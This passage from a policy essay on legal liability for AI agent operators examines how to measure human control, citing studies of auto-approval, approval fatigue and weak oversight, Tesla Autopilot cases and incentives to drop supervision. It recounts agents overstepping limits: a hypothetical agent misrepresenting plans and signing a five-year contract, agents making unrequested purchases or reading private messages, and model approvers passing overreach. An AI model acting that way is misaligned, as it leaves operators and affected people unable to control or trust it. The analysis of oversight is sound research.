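The score is less convincing as a measure of the operator's own control. Interpretation and correction depend heavily on how the developers trained the agent, so a careless operator with a well-trained agent might score the same as a careful operator with a badly trained one. Sahoo gives developers, buyers, commanders and regulators separate duties for each part but doesn't divide the score among them. Sahoo also acknowledges that the six parts still need calibrating against real systems, and that an enemy could push the score down to make the agents stop.

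Nayak and colleagues, who proposed a treaty rule for autonomous cyber weapons, instead use a weighted sum of five dimensions: the operator's understanding of the system (25%), ability to predict it (25%), ability to override it (30%), time to intervene (10%) and ability to audit it afterwards (10%). Written descriptions define points on each scale. For example, override scores 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting requires a channel that may be down, and 1 if a named person can abort at any time.

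A minimum and a weighted sum can rank the same two operators in opposite orders. Take two invented firms and score them on these five dimensions:

| | Understand | Predict | Override | Time | Audit | Weighted sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Firm B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Firm A has far more control by the weighted sum and far less by the minimum. The same reversal occurs with real cases in Nayak and colleagues' table. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, has a higher weighted sum than Triton, an attack on the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant (0.23 against 0.21). But NotPetya's minimum is lower (0.15 against 0.18).

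The better method depends on whether one kind of control can make up for the lack of another. A stop button is useless if the agent finishes before anybody can press it, so for override and time, the lower of the two scores should probably count. A missing audit trail makes it harder to find out what happened, but it doesn't stop anyone from pressing the button, so averaging its score with the rest does less harm. Nayak and colleagues show that a system could score a perfect 1 on four dimensions and only 0.6 on override and still clear one of the thresholds for their sum, so they require a separate check on each dimension.

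They also acknowledge that the weights are illustrative and not fitted to any data. To test the anchors, they had three copies of a language model independently score all twelve cases. The copies agreed closely, with a reliability coefficient of 0.97, but they scored every real case lower than the human authors had. The copies also scored the one invented system that was supposed to pass at 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold. Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that human experts would agree, and a defendant whose liability depended on the difference between 0.91 and 0.81 would hire its own expert to dispute the score.

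A composite score can describe an operator's control at the moment of a harmful act if somebody scores the system then, as Sahoo intends. Nayak and colleagues mostly score whole operations from public reports. Either way, a court would need to accept a list of dimensions, a way to score each one and a rule for combining them, and legislators or regulators would have to settle all three beforehand.

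Logs could reduce the need for judgement. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, object that existing autonomy levels rely on subjective opinion, and they build a score from events that software can record during each task. These events are delegation (somebody hands the agent a task), consultation (the agent asks for information or approval) and collaboration (they work on the task together). In a simulated beer supply chain, the score was only weakly related to costs. More autonomy helped the firms furthest from the customer and hurt those closest. This supports their view that an agent's independence is separate from its competence. But the score describes the agent's independence rather than the operator's control, and a record of a consultation doesn't show whether the person who answered understood the question.

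### Time to stop

A much simpler measure is the time it takes to stop an agent. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A court can understand this number without an expert's help, and an engineer can check it by running a drill.

That kind of figure measures time from the order to stop. For liability, the measurement should start at the first sign of trouble, so that it includes the time to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the stop take effect. The total means little unless it is compared with the time left before the harm becomes irreversible. Nayak and colleagues score their time dimension on the time left, measured from when the operator could see the action to when nobody can undo it.

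Suppose the supplier's five-year offer arrived at 1.30 a.m. and the agent signed it at 2.14, which gave the firm 44 minutes to stop it. The product's stop button might have worked in ten seconds, but with no alert set, the owner would not have seen the offer until about 7 a.m., five and a half hours after it arrived. The firm's real time to stop was therefore more than seven times the time available. An alert loud enough to wake the owner might have cut the time to stop to five minutes.

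This comparison describes the particular act, and a court could make it from the timestamps in an ordinary log plus some evidence about when the owner would have looked. It measures only the capacity to control. An owner who was awake and ready to stop the agent could still have read the email about a second site and thought it was harmless bargaining.

Some actions leave the operator no time to intervene. A payment may be final the moment the agent sends it, so even a 35-second stop is too slow. The operator can only create that time beforehand, for example by making the agent hold every payment for an hour or every contract until 9 a.m. Whether the firm set such a delay is a fairly concrete question for a court.

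## Does human control weaken as agents act more independently?

Many operators will be tempted to switch off an agent's approval requests, as the packaging owner did. If operators generally exercise less control as their agents take on more work, a rule that bases liability on the control they exercise will hold them responsible for a shrinking share of what their agents do.

The share of decisions made by humans shrinks partly because agents take more actions. Suppose the packaging owner makes ten decisions a night. Those decisions cover half of the agent's actions if it takes 20, but only 5% if it takes 200, even though the owner does the same amount of work. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that control is weakening. It would be more worrying if people missed more of the actions they would have wanted to stop.

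### Usage records

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The second is data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, including a sample of 500,000 sessions. A "turn" in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

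| Measure | Lower figure for independence | Higher figure for independence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest Claude Code turns | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (new users) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (new users) | About 9% (experienced users) |
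| Customers' tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

The first row gives the turn length that only one in a thousand turns exceeded. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

These figures could mean that people are losing oversight. Experienced users let the agent run without approval about twice as often as new ones, and people are least involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Anthropic thinks it more likely that experienced users have switched from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would explain why they interrupt more. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions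 fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are a useful safeguard, but much of the control they provide belongs to the developer, who trained the agent to recognise when to ask.

The supervision explanation is probably right for many programmers, but an interruption rate of 9% is still low. According to *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a typical session has about four turns, and each instruction sets off about ten actions. If users interrupt 9% of turns at random, about two-thirds of four-turn sessions have no interruptions. Many interruptions also have little to do with stopping a mistake. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough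 help to continue alone.

The users with 750 sessions were also unusually active. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, in which case the rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% partly reflects which users stayed.

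All of this data comes from one company, Anthropic, which benefits if customers believe that light supervision is safe. In the same report, Anthropic advises governments against requiring people to approve every action. Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper bounds on the involvement it could observe. Customers may also check the work later, where Anthropic can't see them. Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before using it, whereas the packaging owner couldn't test a contract before the agent signed it.

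Anthropic's later figures, published in June, cover about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users whom Claude rated as experts in the task set off 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices. The experts' sessions also succeeded about twice as often by Anthropic's strictest measure. So people who delegate more per instruction tend to understand the work better, which fits the idea that people can control an agent by setting its goal rather than its steps.

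That split would be less reassuring in the packaging deal, where the owner chose the goal but the damage came from the contract length, which the agent chose. The June figures also exclude sessions that run without a user taking part, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and are presumably where people intervene least.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. This high rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because a careful user would also accept nearly everything from an agent that nearly always proposes sensible actions. To find out whether users are paying attention, researchers need to know which proposed actions were bad and count how often users refused them.

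### Experiments

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, did this with 113 Americans who don't work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went further, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan calls these seven actions overreach and compared three ways of controlling them:

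| Who decides | Participants | Average requests per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves or refuses every action | 34 | 18 | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 44 | 10 | 54% |
| The person sets standing rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

Even participants who saw every action allowed four in ten of the actions nobody had requested. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so an operator's sense of control is poor evidence of actual control.

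Firm limits worked in this study, but participants set few of them, so the last row is weak evidence against the caps and limits that would have helped the packaging firm. For each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things, participants could tell the agent to go ahead, to ask first, or never to do it. They chose "ask", which put off the decision, for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreach actions they covered, while people who were asked at the time approved two-thirds of such actions.

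The 60% figure may make people look worse at oversight than they are. Most participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. Excluding that call, the group that saw everything approved 32% of the overreach instead of 40%. Participants also risked none of their own money or messages, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the standing-rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

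Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites to compare four strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. The strategy had a more reliable effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people didn't get correspondingly better at stopping the rest.

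That supports spending effort on preventing bad actions rather than catching them. Chen and colleagues also found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. A single question about the five-year term might have helped the packaging owner more than copies of all the agent's emails.

A third experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest it had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

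Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, and for more of that time they weren't typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore have made the better overseers look less active.

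Programming skill helped. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. This is evidence against the theory that frequent users learn to sense when to step in, at least when nothing on the screen suggests that they should.

Seeing the agent fail didn't make people better at finding hidden faults overall. They fixed 39% of the hidden faults that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. Timing may have mattered, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. If the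 difference holds up, any extra care after a failure fades quickly, and more reliable agents may get less careful supervision because people see them fail less often.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems that performed better with a person in the loop than when the agent worked alone. These experiments are good evidence that oversight is often weak, but poor evidence that it is getting weaker, because none of them followed the same people for months as their agents became more independent.

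### Surveys and interviews

Developers who use agents at work can describe how their habits have changed, though perhaps not accurately. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found that developers oversaw agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Counting approvals would miss most of this oversight. But developers also took shortcuts to save time, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Anyone who did that would have missed the hidden faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

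Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true figure is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

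More than three-quarters of the same people checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 69% interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary. Someone who skims requests to read files but carefully checks requests to delete them may be overseeing an agent quite well, even if their average attention has fallen.

A larger survey gives more reason for concern. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, including destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because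 a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the code.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more independence tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely than others to use safeguards such as restricted access. We would expect them to use more safeguards if experienced users were replacing approval with other kinds of supervision. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents.

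The correlations were modest, though, and 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The sample isn't representative, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had rushed through them. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. If other operators are similar, courts will often lack the records they need to measure control.

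### The argument that agents push people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them ("oversight degrades the overseer"), and describe several ways this could happen.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. An approval request has this effect because it shows the owner what the agent has already decided to do. Repeated requests then tire people, and they stop looking closely.

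Human control can also weaken because operators lose skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that as automation takes over routine work, its operators get less of the practice they need when it fails. An owner who lets an agent negotiate for five years may no longer know what a reasonable packaging contract looks like, and staff hired in that time may never have learned.

People may also lose track of what the agent is doing, partly because it produces plans, messages and results faster than they can review them. Mitchell and colleagues add that, because developers commonly train models on human feedback, careless approvals could teach future agents that people are happy with bad actions.

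The evidence for these mechanisms varies in strength. Decades of research support automation bias and loss of skill, but much of it concerns older kinds of automation. The newer evidence comes largely from chatbots, AI-assisted essay writing and small studies of developers, including an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues that shares an author with this paper. Few people have used capable agents for long enough to show how much skill they lose. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were neither better nor measurably worse at spotting hidden faults. The claim that attention suffers seems well supported, but the claim that agents are already reducing their overseers' skills is still mostly a reasonable prediction.

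Mitchell and colleagues mostly propose remedies for developers and employers. Developers could make people slow down at important points, and employers could rotate overseers and give them regular practice at doing the work themselves. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly recommends assigning oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. The research behind it took place in a computational biology laboratory and, according to a Social Science Research Council summary, found that overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to act before small errors spread. A bookkeeper who has to check 200 emails a day does not have enough time to do this, and is in Elish's moral crumple zone.

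### Three causes of weaker control

The evidence points to three different causes, which reduce different kinds of control:

| Cause | Right to control | Capacity to control | Exercised control | Causal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People pay less attention | Unchanged | Unchanged at first, but falls if skills fade | Falls | Falls |
| Agents become too fast or complex to follow | Unchanged | Falls while the agent is running | Falls | Falls |
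| Agents become better than their overseers | Unchanged | People can still stop the agent, but are less able to improve the result | May stay the same | Falls |

Operators can exercise less control because they pay less attention. If the packaging owner had left approvals on but clicked "approve" without reading the email about a second site, the owner could still have stopped the lie. The owner would have exercised less control, but a log might not show this because it would record an approval. Reducing the firm's liability for this reason would be strange, since not reading the email is the carelessness that a negligence claim would be about. This is an argument against using exercised control to measure what operators owe.

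**Speed and complexity.** Paying more attention won't solve the problem if nobody can keep up. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep pace with the code their agents wrote. One reason may be that agents write faster than people can read. In Anthropic's June figures, Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The median turn in the February data lasted 45 seconds. An operator running several agents at once would fall behind even faster.

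When an agent acts more independently, its operator has less control while it is running but is no less able to set limits beforehand. If an operator says the agent was too fast to follow, a court can ask why the operator let it run that fast without limits, and whether the builder provided any way to slow it down.

When an agent makes fewer mistakes than its overseer, even an attentive overseer with plenty of time may do best to agree with it. The overseer's causal responsibility then falls because relying on the agent is reasonable. Douer and Meyer's ResQu model predicts this drop for weak decision-makers with strong machines. Requiring the overseer to decide independently could cause more harm.

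There are early signs that human control is weakening at the approval step. When a model screened actions in Yan's experiment, it referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Refusing everything the model referred would have blocked all seven, but also three actions the user needed.

Claude Code has a similar optional mode, in which a model handles most approvals. In tests, the model let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic considers this mode much safer than having no approvals, but arguably worse than a person who reviews every action carefully. The experiments suggest that few people are this careful, although the tasks were too different to compare the error rates directly.

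An agent can be better than its owner on average and still be worse at some things. The packaging agent may well negotiate better than its owner, but only the owner knew what the firm needed. An approval step is more likely to help if the owner uses it to check the deal against those needs than to judge how well the agent negotiated.

A court would often need more than the approval itself to tell these causes apart. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper approved the email about the second site after four seconds. If two requests were waiting, the bookkeeper probably wasn't paying attention. If 200 were waiting, the firm had given one person more than anybody could read, and the quick approval was due more to the firm's decision than to the bookkeeper's.

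## Can control be faked, hidden or given up to avoid liability?

Once liability depends on control, operators and developers have a reason to look less in control than they are, to make somebody else look more in control, or to give control up. For example, a firm that gives its bookkeeper 200 emails a day to approve may only be badly organised, but it may also want the bookkeeper to appear responsible for them.

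### Contract labels

Companies often label workers as independent contractors in their contracts because doing so can let the company avoid paying the minimum wage and avoid vicarious liability. Lawyers call it misclassification when the label is wrong.

The leading British case on gig work is *Uber BV v Aslam*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in February 2021. Uber's contracts described its London drivers as independent businesses that sold rides directly to passengers, with Uber acting only as their booking agent. Two former drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday. To win, they had to show that they were "workers", a British category between employees and independent contractors.

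The court unanimously agreed with the drivers. Uber set the fares, wrote the terms, limited contact between drivers and passengers, and used passengers' ratings to decide which drivers to drop. Drivers could decline trips, but the app logged them off for a while if they declined too many. Lord Leggatt explained that starting from the written contract would defeat the purpose of the legislation, because the company that owes the duties usually writes the contract.

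The case was about pay rather than harm to strangers, but a court could apply the same reasoning to AI agents. If the packaging agent's builder says in its terms that the customer supervises every action, a court should give that term little weight if the product has no screen where the customer could do so. Courts may find it easier to check who really has control with agents than with drivers, because they can read an agent's settings and permissions instead of relying on witnesses.

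A company can also change its practice to match the label it gives its workers. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that riders for the delivery company Deliveroo were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade union rights, largely because they could send substitutes. Deliveroo had added that right to a new contract while a union was seeking recognition, but the right was genuine.

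Under the contractor test that Yao favours, which mostly spares users who set only a goal, operators of AI agents could similarly limit their liability by giving vaguer instructions. The packaging firm could face less liability for "Renew at the best price" than for "Renew for one year and don't exaggerate our plans", because the longer instruction directs the agent's methods. If so, the test would discourage operators from giving specific instructions, which is one of the easiest precautions they can take.

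### A human for show

Having a person nominally approve an agent's actions creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where someone is blamed for a system they had little control over. In a claim for damages, though, a firm gains little by blaming its own employee, because it is vicariously liable for what the employee does. It gains more if the approver works for somebody else. Agent builders therefore have a strong motive to make their customers look in control.

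American law adds to this motive when the customer loses money. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, counts 33 states in which injured people recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% (ten states) or 51% (the other 23). Suppose a customer in one of those 23 states loses $100,000 because of an agent. The customer would recover $50,000 if the jury put their fault at 50%, but nothing if it put their fault at 51%. If the jury adds that one point because the customer clicked "approve", the builder saves $50,000.

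Haykel describes an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs in February 2025 without his permission. A developer could argue that Fowler was partly to blame because he had logged the agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details.

Courts need a way to tell real approvers from nominal ones. Slipping invented bad actions into an approver's queue would work better than counting refusals, since an approver can get a perfect ResQu score by refusing a few actions at random. If the bookkeeper approved nine out of ten fake five-year contracts, a court would know roughly how carefully the bookkeeper checked the real ones. The firm would have to run these tests without warning, because most people pay more attention when they expect a test.

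### Handing back before impact

Software can also make a human look in control by handing over at the last moment. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must stay fully attentive. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, began investigating cars that had hit stationary emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, in which Autopilot gave up control an average of less than one second before impact. Anyone who assigned responsibility based only on who was driving at the moment of impact would therefore have blamed the human.

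NHTSA didn't accuse Tesla of designing Autopilot to shift blame. A driver-assistance system may turn off simply because it has finally detected something it can't handle. But the reason makes little difference to a driver who has less than a second to react.

The drivers had also looked as if they were supervising, but having their hands on the wheel was about as weak a sign of supervision as a bookkeeper's click on "approve". In the eleven crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel before the impact, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds beforehand. Nine had received no alert about their attention until the last minute. Where there was video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds.

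NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, after Tesla had issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen its controls on drivers' attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with few restrictions on Autopilot's use. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver either didn't brake or did so less than a second before the crash. In another 55 crashes, drivers seem to have unknowingly switched off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later.

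NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) addresses late handovers by requiring manufacturers to report a serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) mentions plans to turn the order into a formal regulation.

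The order determines only which crashes manufacturers report, but courts could use the same idea to decide liability. Suppose the packaging agent had texted the owner at 2.13 a.m., "Five-year offer received. Reply NO within 60 seconds to decline", and signed at 2.14. The owner would technically have been able to stop the deal. For contracts, a court should look back much further than 30 seconds, at least as far as a person would need to wake up, read the offer and think about it.

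### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla.

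Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame, because the law and the owner's manual require the driver to be in control whether or not Autopilot is on. Blaming the driver had worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In *Benavides*, Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that McGee's carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

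In August 2025, the jury divided responsibility between a careless driver and Tesla, whose system he had relied on too much. It found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered the company to pay $243 million. About $43 million of this was Tesla's share of the compensation. The other $200 million was punitive damages, so the total depended little on Tesla's 33% share.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Carrier Management (2026), and Tesla appealed. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting the appeal argue that McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee was in control if control means having a foot on the pedal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports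 that three states' attorneys general want the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### When less oversight means less liability

An operator can also actually give up control. Suppose an agent working without oversight causes other people an average of £100,000 of harm a year. Oversight would cut this to £40,000 and cost the operator £30,000 in staff time. The total cost of harm and oversight would then be £70,000 instead of £100,000, so the oversight is worth having.

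Now suppose a court makes the operator pay 80% of the harm if it oversees the agent and 20% if it doesn't, because an operator that isn't watching has less control. With oversight, the operator pays £32,000 for harm and £30,000 for staff. Without it, the operator pays only £20,000. Here are its costs under that rule and two others, in thousands of pounds a year:

| Rule | Without oversight | With oversight | What the operator does |
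|---|---|---|---|
| Share falls from 80% to 20% if oversight stops | 20 | 32 + 30 = 62 | Drops oversight |
| Operator pays for all the harm | 100 | 40 + 30 = 70 | Keeps oversight |
| Share stays at 80%, based on capacity to control | 80 | 32 + 30 = 62 | Keeps oversight |

Under the first rule, the operator saves £42,000 by dropping oversight, while the total cost rises by £30,000. If the operator's share fell only from 80% to 65%, it would keep oversight, because it would pay £65,000 without it, which is more than it pays with it. A fixed share can also lead the operator to drop oversight if the share is too low. At 40%, the operator would pay £40,000 without oversight and £46,000 with it. With these numbers, a fixed share has to be above 50% for the operator to keep oversight.

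Supporters of a sliding scale can fairly object that few of them would apply it so mechanically. Interface, for example, would keep users answerable for how they choose and oversee an agent. An ordinary negligence rule would also work here, because an operator that dropped such worthwhile oversight would be careless and could owe the full £100,000, while one that kept it would pay only the £30,000 for staff. But the court would need to distinguish real oversight from a bookkeeper who just clicks "approve".

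Full liability doesn't require that judgement, and it also lets operators drop oversight that isn't worth its cost. If oversight cost £70,000 instead of £30,000, the total cost with oversight would be £110,000, and an operator who paid for everything would sensibly go without it.

### Paying the operator to keep watching

The example leaves out whoever pays for the rest of the harm. If that is the developer, it pays £80,000 when the operator drops oversight but only £8,000 when the operator keeps it. Continued oversight saves the developer £72,000, and the operator would need only £42,000 to continue it. If the developer paid the operator £50,000, perhaps as a discount for leaving approvals on, the operator's cost would fall from £20,000 to £12,000 and the developer's from £80,000 to £58,000. The operator would then have reason to keep the oversight even under the badly designed scale.

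Economists have made a similar argument about employers. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Alan Sykes, 1984) explains that if employer and employee can both afford to pay for the harm and can bargain easily, it matters much less which of them is liable, because they can agree that whoever can prevent the harm more cheaply will do so. Vicarious liability matters more when the employee can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) shows that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to avoid it. *The Cost of Delegated Control* (Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Francesco Parisi, 2003) examines vicarious liability as a way to make a solvent principal control an agent who can't pay. This approach works best when the principal can control the agent at a reasonable cost.

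An AI agent is an extreme case, because it can neither pay nor agree to be more careful in return for a discount. Only the people and companies around it can bargain. If the law assigns 80% of the harm to the agent, the victims bear that share. The packaging supplier would have paid something for the firm to keep approvals on, but it didn't know about the settings and had no reason to ask.

A deal between developer and operator also depends on checking that the operator does the work. Under the sliding scale, an operator could take the £50,000, approve everything unread, and then truthfully tell the court that it had hardly any control. It would end up £42,000 better off than an operator that did the work, unless the developer could prove the breach and recover its money. Developers can see how long customers spend on each approval, so they are probably better placed than courts to notice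 when approvals go unread.

### Operators who can't pay

Companies can weaken full liability by limiting what they have to lose. Suppose the £100,000 of average harm is a 10% chance each year of a £1 million loss, which oversight would cut to 4%. A firm runs the agent through a subsidiary that has only £200,000 and can't pay more than that. The subsidiary's expected cost is £20,000 without oversight and £38,000 with it, made up of £8,000 in expected damages and £30,000 for staff. It will therefore drop oversight, even though it is legally liable for the full loss.

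The subsidiary would decide differently only if it had more than £500,000 at stake. Legislators could require companies to have enough assets or insurance before they run risky agents. Insurance would encourage oversight only if insurers charged more for unsupervised agents, so insurers would also have to verify whether their customers supervise their agents.

### Judging by what the operator could have done

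If liability depends on an operator's capacity to control an agent, as in the last row of the table, the operator gains nothing by not monitoring it. But operators can also give up capacity, for example by choosing a product with no stop button or running more agents than anyone could follow. A court would therefore have to examine the operator's original choice of agent and settings.

After an accident, a lawyer can always think of another precaution, so there is a danger of judging by hindsight. Much of the *Benavides* appeal is about this. The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads like the one in Key Largo, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and made the car brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The business groups reply that none of this was standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have made cars stop for hazards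 that weren't there and caused other collisions. Florida law limits hindsight by judging a product against the state of the art when it was made. Courts could similarly judge the packaging owner by the settings that the product offered at the time.

### Missing records

Most of these remedies depend on records, and the company being sued often holds them. Moments after McGee's crash, his car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected and marked its own copy for deletion. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the plaintiffs tried for years to get the snapshot, but Tesla said it didn't have it. In October 2024, a hacker working with the plaintiffs opened a copy of the data from the car's computer and found what the plaintiffs needed within minutes. Tesla later told the court that the snapshot had been on its servers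 all along.

The car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. Tesla's lawyer argued that the data showed an attentive driver could have reacted in time. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. In American federal courts, if a party permanently loses electronic records, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party (an "adverse inference") only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that loses records through carelessness faces milder penalties, and one that never kept any has usually not destroyed evidence.

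Yao would treat missing or selectively designed logs as evidence of a defective product. Courts could then draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or make that party prove its case. This would remove most of the advantage of keeping no records.

An adverse inference could also punish the wrong party. The packaging firm can't see or repair the builder's logging system, so a gap in the log shouldn't count against the firm unless the firm caused it. Some gaps have innocent causes. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, but airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. An adverse inference seems fair when a builder could easily have kept the record, but less so when the builder had a good reason not to, such as protecting customers' privacy.

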